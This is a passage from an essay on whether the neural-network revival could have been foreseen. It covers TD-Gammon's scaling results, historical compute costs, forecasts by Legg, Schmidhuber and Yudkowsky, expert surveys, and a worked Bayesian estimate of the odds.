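*P*ₜ is the estimate at time *t*, and the sum runs over every position *k* so far in the game. ∇*P*ₖ shows how the estimate for position *k* would change if each weight increased slightly. Tesauro set α, which controls the size of the changes, to 0.1. He set λ, which determines how much of the adjustment reaches earlier positions, to 0.7. A position three moves back therefore gets 0.7³, or about a third, of the latest position's adjustment.

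Tesauro did not expect much from this. The untrained network played at random, and its games could last thousands of moves. No theory showed that the method would work with many layers, and he thought bigger networks might find worse solutions. He tested the networks against Gammontool, a program about as good as typical commercial ones. Human beginners win about 40% of games against it, intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

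| Network | Hidden units | Training | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Any | None | About 1% |
| Trained on human experts' moves | Best of up to 40 | More than 15,000 positions | 59.4% |
| Trained by self-play, raw board only | 40 | 200,000 games | 66.2% |
| Trained by self-play, with hand-designed features | 80 | More than 300,000 games | 73% |

The third network began with no knowledge of good play, yet it came to play as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts and won a computer championship in 1989. Self-taught networks played even better when he also gave them Neurogammon's hand-designed features. Play generally improved as he added hidden units. Tesauro called this "good scaling behavior" in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) and expected more hidden units and more games to bring further gains.

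His figures are also relevant to Minsky and Papert's warning that training would become impractical in large networks. The number of games needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and so did the computing time per game. Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplied the total time by about four. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the twentyfold increase in training when the early parity experiments went from two inputs to four.

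Later versions came close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against top players in 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 in 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 in 40 against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. The loss per game fell from about 0.25 points to 0.025. But dice make such short series unreliable, and the later versions also searched two moves ahead. According to *TD-Gammon*, the world champion beat the program by only 8 points in a 100-game series in 1998. By then, experts had started to copy some of its opening moves.

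The best hand-built rival was Hans Berliner's BKG, which won a short match against the world champion in 1979. Robertie estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0. So by the early 1990s a network had overtaken decades of hand-designed backgammon programs, and its developer had published evidence that larger networks played better.

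Tesauro also explained why backgammon might be a special case. Dice force the program to explore many different positions, and they help ensure that even random games eventually end. A small change in a position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which makes that chance easier to learn to estimate. A program that judges positions by a simple weighted sum of the pieces on the board plays better than a human beginner, so training has a good start. He did not expect chess or Go to offer the same advantages. A careful forecaster in 1998 should have accepted the scaling result for backgammon and been unsure whether it held elsewhere.

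### How early someone could have trained it

Epoch AI estimates that training TD-Gammon took 1.8 × 10^13 operations. Its estimates can be off by a factor of 3, 10 or even 30, depending on how much is known about a system, but this one is plausible. Tesauro's largest network trained for over a month on a workstation, and a machine doing 7 million operations a second would do about 1.8 × 10^13 operations in a month.

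According to the museum placard quoted in *Freon and wire* (2026), the first CDC 7600, a supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received in January 1969, cost $5.1 million and did 36 million operations a second. The Mimms Museum lists a peak speed of 160 million operations a second for the Cray-1A, a supercomputer of the 1970s. The DARPA study of 1988 put the speed of a VAX, a common laboratory computer, at 100,000 interconnects a second, or about 200,000 operations. Dividing the number of operations each training run needed by these speeds gives the following times.

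| Network | Operations | CDC 7600 | Cray-1A | VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) | 2.8 × 10^10 | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 39 hours |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 22 hours | 5 hours | 5 months |
| TD-Gammon (1992) | 1.8 × 10^13 | 6 days | 31 hours | Nearly 3 years |
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 | Over 400 years | 93 years | 74,000 years |

The supercomputer times are too short, because real programs rarely reach a machine's peak speed. Cunningham (1986), in *desktop super computers*, passed on measurements from Argonne National Laboratory and warned that many were well below the theoretical figures. At a tenth of their peak speeds, the CDC 7600 would have needed two months for TD-Gammon, and the Cray would have needed 13 days. Another message in *desktop super computers* rates a VAX at about a million instructions a second, so it would have needed seven months even if every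 instruction had been a useful operation.

Papert was right that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s could have run on the computers of 1970. A CDC 7600 could have run NETtalk in less than three hours, even at a tenth of its peak speed. But researchers in 1970 did not know of an efficient way to train hidden units. Gwern gives this too little weight when he says that earlier backpropagation would hardly have mattered.

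Money would have been an obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one. Spread over five years of constant use, the price of a CDC 7600 comes to about $2,800 a day. At that rate, one TD-Gammon run would have cost about $16,000 at full speed, or $160,000 at a tenth of that speed, before paying any staff. A few wasted runs could have used up the $40,000 or $50,000 that the Office of Naval Research had to offer. ARPA could have afforded many more runs, but it preferred symbolic AI.

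Gwern's stronger point is about those wasted runs. Tesauro had to tune the settings, and relied on backpropagation and a learning rule Richard Sutton published in 1988. If finding the right settings and methods had taken 100 full-sized runs, a CDC 7600 at a tenth of its peak speed would have needed 16 years. But most of the trials did not have to be full-sized. Tesauro's smallest network trained in several hours on the workstation, so the CDC 7600 could have trained it in about a day, even at that reduced speed. Someone in the 1970s who had the right training methods could therefore have seen the upward slope before asking anyone to pay for a large run.

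An impressive backgammon program in 1975 would still have been far from a revival of neural networks. TD-Gammon appeared in the early 1990s, and researchers still abandoned neural networks a few years later. Nobody could have followed the 1975 program with a success on photographs, because AlexNet needed about 26,000 times as much computation and more than a million labelled pictures that did not yet exist. Gwern is probably right that networks could not have taken over AI in the 1970s, but they could have produced strong isolated results much earlier than they did.

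For a forecaster at the end of 1998, the most informative fact about TD-Gammon was that it could make as many training examples as it needed by playing more games. It therefore avoided the shortage that worried Bienenstock and Geman, and on that task networks kept improving as they grew. For vision, this would have suggested watching for a very large collection of labelled photographs, which ImageNet provided eleven years later.

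## Forecasters who expected the revival and forecasters who did not

Before 2012, most published AI forecasts were about when machines would match human intelligence, and few were about which method would get there. Forecasters' opinions of neural networks appear mainly in the reasons they gave. None of the forecasters below named 2012 or predicted that neural networks would overtake SVMs at image recognition, so even the successful ones predicted something less specific than the revival.

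### Forecasts that favoured learning networks

One of the best forecasts came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1963 article in which Shannon called simulating the brain's nerve cells important work "with a long-range future". But he did not expect spectacular results for a decade or two. Simulated networks had a few thousand cells at best, while the brain was thought to have ten billion, and nobody knew how to connect that many. Backpropagation became famous 23 years after the article. Shannon thought a breakthrough in the study of nerve cells might speed up progress, but the revival owed more to faster computers and labelled data.

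Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecasts deserve less credit, although his laboratory built some of the networks that won contests. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he expected history to converge on an "Omega point" between 2030 and 2040, when a single machine would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined. He relied on Moore's Law and a supposed pattern of revolutions coming faster and faster, and was convinced that software would keep up with hardware.

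The hardware part looks much too early. Moravec estimated that matching one brain takes 10^14 instructions a second, so matching the brains of all 6.6 billion people alive in 2006 would take roughly 7 × 10^23. If speeds keep doubling every 20 months, supercomputers, which reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, would be that fast in the mid-2050s, and a single graphics chip would be that fast in about 2080.

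Schmidhuber was also confident in methods other than neural networks. In June 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely an AI was to improve itself to far beyond human level within hours or days. He answered that the chance was high for the next few decades because "some of our own work seems to be almost there" (XiXiDu, 2011, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*). His main example was the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be useful. He did not list his laboratory's neural network, which had won the Chinese handwriting contest only a month earlier. The omission is partly explained by the question, which was about self-improvement. Elsewhere he argued that cheaper computing was making neural networks practical, but by then they had started to win contests.

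Schmidhuber's grander claims made it easy to ignore his results. Weird Things' *new name, new accent, same old singularity…*, a sceptical blog post from March 2012, granted that he was a serious researcher but mocked his public talk about the Omega point. His group had broken the CIFAR-10 record a month earlier. A reader who judged the laboratory by that talk would have missed one of the year's strongest signals of the revival.

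Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029. He based this mainly on computing power, which he thought was growing at an accelerating rate, and on copying methods from the brain. Computing power kept growing, but the acceleration did not last. His forecast gave a date for human-level AI but little help in choosing between learning methods.

### Shane Legg's forecasts

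Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published forecasts that are easier to check because he gave numbers and reviewed them every year. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported the figures that same month, which provides a second record of the forecast's date.

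Legg's reasons included the speed of training on graphics cards, which few others were following. He had read that these cards made training deep belief networks about 100 times faster. This was probably the Stanford result, which reported a speedup of at most 70 times. He concluded that finding the right algorithms had replaced computing power as the main obstacle. He was also impressed by evidence that the brain learns from rewards much as TD-Gammon did. He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks or one of several related methods would be able to do the job of the brain's cortex in an intelligent machine.

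At the end of 2011, the last cut-off date, he left his dates unchanged and added a forecast of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of them learned. This is the clearest prediction among these forecasts that learned systems would beat programmed ones.

| Legg's forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
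| A supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second by 2020 | 2009 | One reached that speed in 2022 |
| Deep belief networks explained and replicated by the early 2020s | 2009 | Deep networks spread everywhere, but nobody has a complete theory of them |
| Learned systems able to do the cortex's job by about 2019 | 2009 | Partly right, though mostly with other kinds of network |
| A "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | 2011 | DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, roughly fits |
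| Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 | 2009 | Depends on the definition, and his range runs to 2036 |

The second row comes from a talk Legg gave in London, which Wood (2009) described two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The talk also shows that Legg had not settled on neural networks. One of his examples of progress was MC-AIXI, a general learning program not based on neural networks, which had taught itself noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man. It was due to move on to draughts and chess, but neural networks eventually did far more with games than MC-AIXI.

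Legg's timing was fairly good, though he was usually a few years early. His confidence was harder to justify. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about the future of AI, pointed out in a comment that equally able people disagreed with Legg, and asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named an expert in both AI and neuroscience, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who disagreed strongly. In a later interview, Legg gave 2050 as the year by which he was 90% sure human-level AI would arrive. His 2009 range had left at most a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2036, so either he had become less sure or he had not been as sure in 2009 as he said.

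Legg's forecast was not independent either. He has since said that he got the idea that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades from one of Kurzweil's books. He also helped bring about what he predicted, since his own company built Gato.

### Yudkowsky's case against neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, dismissed neural networks in several essays in 2007 and 2008. He described them as the idea outsiders always propose when they want to sound original. People had been calling them a revolutionary new approach for three decades, he wrote, and there was "still no general intelligence". He also thought that a network loosely modelled on the brain shouldn't be expected to think for that reason, since an earthworm has a brain too.

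Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a 2008 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. Supporters of neural networks had reasoned that because logical AI had failed, intelligence must not be logical, and so neural networks were the answer. Yudkowsky objected that this works only if logic and neural networks are the only two choices. Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities, fit neither category. He had also seen a robot that fit neither category learn to run in about a minute. It used about twenty artificial neurons that its builders had copied from biology and understood one by one. He argued that no number of failed logical programs would show what would succeed.

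Despite his tone, Yudkowsky conceded that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems and involved deeper mathematics than the logical programs did. He also said that thirty years without "real AI" did not, by itself, justify any conclusion about networks. But in the comments he told someone posting as Marvin Minsky, "I'm no fan of neurons". The commenter believed, while admitting to having no decent proof, that even networks with many layers could not tell whether a figure was connected unless they had about as many layers as the picture had points.

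His point about the false choice was correct, but it only removes a bad argument for neural networks and is not evidence that they will fail. The essay did not discuss error rates, training sets or the cost of computing, although the 2003 digit record and the layer-by-layer method of 2006 were both public. He put more weight on software than on hardware. dw2's *anticipating the singularity* (2008) repeats his comparison of a 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 factoring method with a 1977 home computer running a 2007 method. It illustrates that better algorithms can make up for slow machines, but someone who took it as the general rule would have had less reason to follow the price of graphics cards.

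He also objected to neural networks on safety grounds. In 2008 he wrote that nobody could see how a network reached its decisions, and that this made networks a poor basis for an AI that had to keep its goals while improving itself. That is a reason for not wanting networks to succeed, but it isn't evidence about whether they would.

Readers have since argued about these essays. Critics say that he was wrong about which research would pay off, and that he was enthusiastic only about systems whose builders understood every part. One defender replied that the networks of 2007 were not the ones that later worked, because researchers still had to find better designs and buy faster computers. The defender also suggested that he might have kept quiet about the promise of networks for safety's sake. A critic answered that he could then have avoided the subject instead of repeatedly making fun of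 it. The critics' argument is stronger. A forecaster in 2008 needed to judge where research on networks was heading, and someone who followed his essays would have expected less of it. But he named no date or probability, so nobody can score him as strictly as the loser of a bet like those between Jackel and Vapnik.

### A sceptic who counted breakthroughs

Daniel Burfoot, who commented on the Schmidhuber interview in 2011, made a more careful sceptical forecast. He measured progress in fundamental innovations on the scale of information theory or Vapnik's theory of learning. He thought that one arrived about every 25 years and that human-level AI needed between three and seven more. He therefore gave it a 10% chance by 2050 and 50% by 2150. (Three to seven innovations at that rate would actually take until between 2086 and 2186.)

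He also said he would expect human-level AI within five years if a program not designed for chess beat a human master. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used a neural network and learned several board games by playing against itself, was far stronger than human masters. He considered it "impossibly distant" that a program might generate pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people, but neural networks now do this routinely.

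His mistake was probably to count innovations that were mostly mathematical theories, because the revival needed hardly any new theory. Paul Christiano, another commenter, also questioned his assumption of a constant rate, because the number of people working on hard technical problems was growing exponentially.

### What the surveys found

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. All but four were doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. The approaches offered in the survey included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. No single approach had strong support from more than a few people. Probability theory had the most support. But Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011),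 in *How long until human-level AI?*, report that a majority preferred to combine several approaches.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that respondents moved their forecasts by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding (a typing error made it $1 billion for some of them). Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few talented people. Neural networks improved largely because people spent far more on computing and data, so this group was wrong about what was limiting AI, as well as unsure which method to favor.

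*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies collected at an Oxford conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. One question asked how closely the first human-level AI would resemble the brain. Of the 32 people who answered it, eight expected a direct copy of a brain, 12 expected something inspired by biology and 12 expected something wholly artificial. Counts like these would often arise by chance even if each answer were equally likely. The answers also don't show how many people expected neural networks, which a respondent could have classed as either biologically inspired or wholly artificial.

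In the largest survey, neural networks ranked respectably but did not stand out. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. People could choose as many approaches as they liked.

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science (the study of how minds work) | 47.9% |
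| Designs that join several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from computer models of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems that reason by logic | 21.3% |
| None, because it will never happen | 17.8% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Respondents gave these answers between November 2012 and about May 2013, after the ImageNet result, yet about 60% did not choose neural networks. The revival combined neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. These ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, but the published figures do not show how many people chose all three. The most popular answer was cognitive science, which Legg had dismissed in 2009 as "shaky and speculative".

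Müller and Bostrom warned that their list was an eclectic mix and that the particular options were not very significant. They received 170 replies to 549 invitations, or 31%, and the rate varied a great deal:

- 65% (72 of 111) at two conferences on general AI
- 49% (43 of 88) at a conference on the philosophy of AI
- 29% (29 of 100) among the most cited AI authors
- 10% (26 of about 250) in the Greek AI association

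Enthusiasts for general AI supplied 42% of the answers and the most cited authors 17%. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups except on copying a whole brain, which 46% of the general AI group and none of the most cited authors chose. But only 29 of the most cited authors replied, so Müller and Bostrom could have missed quite large differences between the groups on neural networks.

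### A narrow pool of forecasts

Too few kinds of people made the old forecasts to show which kind of forecaster did best. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews conducted in 2011 and 2012 by Alexander Kruel, who interviewed Schmidhuber under the name XiXiDu. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but only 19 would bring the total to 65.) AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that 20 of Kruel's interviewees gave full sets of dates, and that their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035.

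The people who assembled the collection were working with Yudkowsky's institute and may have found mostly forecasts that circulated among people they knew. Muehlhauser suspects that machine-learning researchers would have found quite different ones. Forecasts can differ greatly depending on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 people said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

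For 1971 to 1992, the collection contains only three forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power to the point where it would match the brain's. This was the right trend to follow, but three forecasts by two people are too few to show that the method is reliable.

### A better method or a lucky conviction

Gwern writes that events went much as Schmidhuber, Moravec and a few others predicted, and asks whether everyone else was wrong or just unlucky. One reason for caution is that people stubbornly back many different approaches, and we remember those whose approach succeeded.

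Suppose 100 people each back one of ten approaches. Ten of them use a method that picks the winner half the time, while the other 90 rely on conviction and are right one time in ten. About 14 people will pick the winner, but only 5 of them will have used the method. If all 14 then answer an unrelated question of the same difficulty, on average 2.5 of the methodical people and 0.9 of the others will be right again, so the methodical people will make up nearly three-quarters of those who were right twice. We learn much more about a forecaster from a second success than from the first, provided the two questions are unrelated.

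Legg's record comes closest to passing such a test. His forecasts about supercomputers and general learned systems were only two or three years early, and he gave specific reasons that other people could check. But the forecasts were not independent, because they all depended on computing power continuing to grow. His main date also stayed at 2025 for more than ten years, which could mean either that the forecast was accurate or that he was not responding to new evidence. It would help to know what evidence would have made him change it.

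Schmidhuber's record looks more like conviction joined to real technical skill. He was right about neural networks, but equally confident about the Gödel machine and the Omega point. Armstrong and Sotala sorted AI predictions into types, one of which is the claim that a particular plan will succeed if someone carries it out. Much of what Schmidhuber said about his own research is of this type. A researcher who is excellent at judging whether a plan is workable can still be poor at predicting when, or whether, it will beat its rivals.

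Short-term questions with clear answers would have helped separate the two explanations. Sandberg and Bostrom included one, asking how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One question cannot identify a good forecaster, but thirty could have shown whose probabilities to trust. Asking the same people each year what error rate they expected on TIMIT or ImageNet would have been even better, because it would have tested their judgement of neural networks directly.

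## Weighing the signals: false alarms, base rates and a worked probability

A signal helps a forecaster only if it appears more often before successes than before failures. Several of the signals that preceded the revival were already present in 1988, but over the next ten years researchers took up neural networks and then started leaving them for support vector machines.

### False alarms

Someone who followed neural networks in 1988 had many reasons to be excited. MIT Lincoln Laboratory counted about 2,000 people at the first large conference in June 1987 (Olazaran's figure is 1,500) and about 750 at another in Denver that November. The field had just gained an international society and a journal. Employees at many companies met over lunch to discuss neural networks on their own time. When DARPA asked for position papers, it received almost 300. Computers had also been getting cheaper for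 decades.

A forecaster who concluded from all this that neural networks would one day dominate AI would have been right, but would have been wrong to expect it within ten years, so the two questions need separate probabilities.

Bernard Widrow, who directed the DARPA study, wrote in February 1988 that hype had accompanied the field's solid achievements, and that researchers still had to show that neural networks could solve important, difficult problems better than any other method. Such evidence did not appear on several tasks at once until 2011.

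Expert systems had produced the same signals, and stronger ones, a few years earlier. According to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, a program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in 1981. DARPA began its own ten-year programme in 1983, whose goals included a general-purpose expert system and a self-driving vehicle. The market for expert systems still collapsed in the late 1980s. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of DARPA's programme, Roland and Shiman found that even the people who ran it disagree about what it achieved.

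| Approach and date | Crowds and publicity | New money | Cheaper computers | Wide wins on shared tests | Leading approach ten years later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, 1960 | Yes | Small grants | Yes | No | No |
| Expert systems, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but companies reported savings | No |
| Neural networks, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Neural networks, 2011 | Little outside speech research | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes |

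Four cases cannot prove much, especially as two involve the same approach. But crowds and money came before all three failures and were mostly missing before the success. They seem to reflect how exciting an idea is, which has little to do with whether it will work on a large scale.

Computers became cheaper before every success and every failure. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if an approach will succeed than if it will fail. If a signal appears before 60% of successes and 20% of failures, its ratio is 3. A signal that always appears, as falling computer prices did, has a ratio of 1 and should not change a forecast. To learn anything from the trend in computing, a forecaster has to ask a narrower question, such as whether a network of a particular size has just become affordable.

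### Ten approaches that had fallen from favour

A forecaster also needs a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. No official list of dismissed approaches exists, so the cases below are those that meet three conditions. The approach had its own researchers, companies or public programme by the early 1990s. Its supporters offered it as a way to build intelligent machines or the computers they run on. By about 2000, most AI researchers were ignoring it or had turned away from it. The list excludes neural networks because their comeback prompted it.

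An approach counts as having returned if leading AI systems in 2026 use recognisably the same idea. The scores are judgements.

| Approach | The idea | Returned by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | Write facts and rules as logical statements and let the computer draw conclusions | No |
| Expert systems | Encode a specialist's knowledge as rules | No |
| Lisp machines | Build computers specially for the main language of symbolic AI | No |
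| Hand-coded common sense | Enter everyday knowledge one fact at a time, as Cyc did | No |
| Translation by rules | Translate with hand-written grammars and dictionaries | No |
| Optical neural hardware | Store and apply a network's weights with light | No |
| Genetic programming | Mutate programs at random and keep the best | Partly |
| Neural network chips | Build digital chips specially for neural networks | Yes |
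| Reinforcement learning | Learn from rewards, as TD-Gammon did | Yes |
| Mixtures of experts | Split a network into parts and send each input to only a few of them | Yes |

Reinforcement learning has made the most impressive comeback. In 1988 the field was so small that two of its founders, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, sat on the DARPA study's theory panel alongside the neural network researchers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists it as one of the four main sources of progress. Genetic programming is a borderline case. Some recent systems keep the best of many candidate programs, but they use a language model to propose changes rather than mutating programs at random.

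Machine translation shows why the rule has to be about methods rather than goals. As Muehlhauser recounts, an American committee reported in 1966 that nobody had a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for the work. Computers now translate very well using neural networks, so people in 1966 were right to dismiss hand-written translation rules but wrong if they dismissed machine translation altogether.

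Three of the ten approaches returned, or four if genetic programming is counted. With so few cases, three out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. That range accounts only for sampling error, and there are several other reasons to distrust the three-in-ten figure.

- People remember approaches that came back. If 50 more approaches met the rule and vanished without anyone now thinking to list them, the rate would be 3 in 60, or 5%.
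- The three returns were not separate events. All of them came back as ways of training, building or running neural networks, so they may amount to one success counted three times.
- A different judgement about one row changes the answer. Reinforcement learning always kept an active minority of researchers, and without it the count is two out of nine.
- Being a useful part of leading systems is much less than taking over nearly all of AI. None of the ten did that. Even so, zero out of ten is compatible with a rate as high as about 26%.

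A forecaster in 1998 could not have used most of these outcomes, because they came later. They are useful here only for checking whether a starting probability is reasonable.

### Papers that slept

Studies of scientific papers have far larger samples. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly begin to cite. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) found 1,035,533 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year in their first ten years, then checked how many woke up in the next ten.

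| Citations a year after waking, at least | Papers | Share of the sleepers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 389 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10 | 41 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 in 148,000 |
| 50 | 0 | None |

Papers that had slept for only five years were about three times as likely to wake at the lowest of these levels. Of about 1.5 million such papers, 1,801 did, or 1 in 850. At least among papers, then, those neglected for longer are less likely to revive. Using the same definition as for the 389 physics papers, van Raan found 367 sleeping beauties in engineering and computer science. More than half of the sleeping beauties he studied were about practical applications.

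The rate depends heavily on the definition. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier estimate that 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. Works in Progress' *Waking up science’s sleeping beauties* reports a rate of about 0.01% from the 2004 study that introduced the term "sleeping beauty". Both are shares of all papers, but a forecaster judging a neglected idea needs the share of neglected papers that later become highly cited.

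Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided choosing thresholds. They gave each paper a score,

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, and ℓₜ is the height in that year of a straight line drawn from the paper's first year to its best one. The sum stops at the best year. A paper whose citations climb steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years stays on the line and scores 0. One that gets nothing for ten years and then 20 citations scores 90. If it has to wait twenty years for the same 20, it scores 190.

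Across 22 million papers, the scores showed no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, so the number of sleeping beauties depends on how long a sleep and how big an awakening we choose to require. Ke and colleagues also found that physics papers on the same topic tended to wake together. That fits the ten approaches above, where one revival brought several others with it.

Some searches for sleeping beauties cannot show how often neglected papers become famous. Hu, Chen and Cui searched the 5,425 most cited AI papers published between 1990 and 2010. That is a sensible way to find neglected classics and to count how many famous papers were once neglected, but it leaves out the neglected papers that never became famous. People who defend an unpopular idea by pointing out that neural networks were once unpopular make the mistake of ignoring the unpopular ideas that stayed unpopular.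 Filippo Radicchi, who worked with Ke, told Nature (2015) that a ten-year-old paper with no citations will probably never get any.

But a dismissed approach is not much like an uncited paper. Neural networks had conferences, commercial products and thousands of citations even when most researchers thought little of them. The rate for papers is surely too low for dismissed approaches like this, and the rate from the list of ten is probably too high. The two rates differ by a factor of about 800. A starting probability of 5% lies between them, but it is a rough estimate, not a measurement.

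### From signals to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

Each *L* is the likelihood ratio of one signal. A dismissed approach with a 5% chance of becoming dominant has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose a specialist in a rival method gets a good result with the approach, its error keeps falling in larger versions, and the hardware it needs has become affordable. If the first two signals have ratios of 3 and the third has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 13.5. The new odds are 13.5 to 19, a probability of about 42%.

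Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both among approaches that succeed and among those that fail. These three may not be, because cheaper hardware could have made both the larger versions and the specialist's good result possible. The forecaster would then have counted one piece of news three times. One rough correction is to take the square root of the combined ratio, which is about 3.7. That makes the odds 3.7 to 19, or a probability of about 16%. The three signals together then count for only slightly more than one of the strong ones alone.

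The starting probability matters at least as much as the overlap.

| Starting probability | Signals independent | Signals overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 4% |
| 5% | 42% | 16% |
| 10% | 60% | 29% |
| 30% | 85% | 61% |

Two reasonable people can therefore look at the same evidence and arrive at probabilities of 4% and 85%. Most of that disagreement comes from the base rate, which is the least certain number in the calculation. The calculation is still worth doing because people can then see which number they disagree about.

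### The five cut-off dates

The same method gives a rough estimate, at each cut-off date, of the probability that neural networks will ever overtake other methods in both speech and image recognition. Every ratio in the table is a judgement made by somebody who knew the outcome. Each row starts again from 5% and uses all the evidence published by that date.

| End of | Small experiments | Results against rivals | Compute and data | Combined ratio | Chance of ever overtaking |
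|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 8% to 14% |
| 1998 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8% to 11% |
| 2003 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 12% to 26% |
| 2009 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | 20% to 56% |
| 2011 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 120 | 37% to 86% |

The lower figure in each range takes the square root of the combined ratio, and the higher one assumes that the signals are independent.

By 1988 backpropagation had trained hidden units, which counts somewhat in favour of networks, but the parity results were discouraging and few people had compared networks with other methods. The 5% starting probability is arguably too low for that year, since experts were divided and had not dismissed the approach. By 1998 TD-Gammon had improved with size. The cheque reader roughly cancels out the failures on larger images and the good results of SVMs. The ratio for compute is below 1 because much faster machines had not brought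 the expected success.

For 2003, the digit record and Microsoft's experiments with more text and faster machines add a little evidence. By 2009 researchers had trained deeper networks, graphics processors had made large ones practical to train, and ImageNet had begun to supply labelled photographs. The large ratio for 2011 reflects the wins on telephone speech and traffic signs. Different teams got those results on very different tasks, so the results overlap less than the earlier evidence did, and the higher end of the range is more reasonable than for the other dates.

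A sceptic could fairly object that a ratio of 10 is too high, because traffic signs are easy to tell apart and the older speech method could match the network when it had far more data. With a ratio of 3, the range for 2011 falls to between 24% and 65%. The sceptic would still have to take neural networks much more seriously than most vision researchers did.

To estimate the chance of success within ten years, a forecaster also has to judge how soon success would come if it came at all.

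| End of | If they ever overtake, chance that it happens within ten years (judgement) | Chance of overtaking within ten years | Did they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 20% | 2% to 3% | No |
| 1998 | 30% | 2% to 3% | No |
| 2003 | 40% | 5% to 10% | Yes |
| 2009 | 60% | 12% to 33% | Yes |
| 2011 | 80% | 29% to 69% | Yes |

The figure for 1988 is low because, on the trend in computing power, large networks would stay out of reach until well after 1998. In 2003, a careful forecaster using these numbers would have called the revival unlikely, and at the end of 2009 would still have given it at most about a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten years. But the higher figures rose from 3% in 1998 to 33% in 2009, a large enough change to have justified paying for a few inexpensive tests.

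### How well experts have predicted AI since 2022

The calculation has left out expert opinion. Experts' recent accuracy helps show how much weight their opinion deserves. Since 2022, several groups have recorded dated predictions about AI that others could check.

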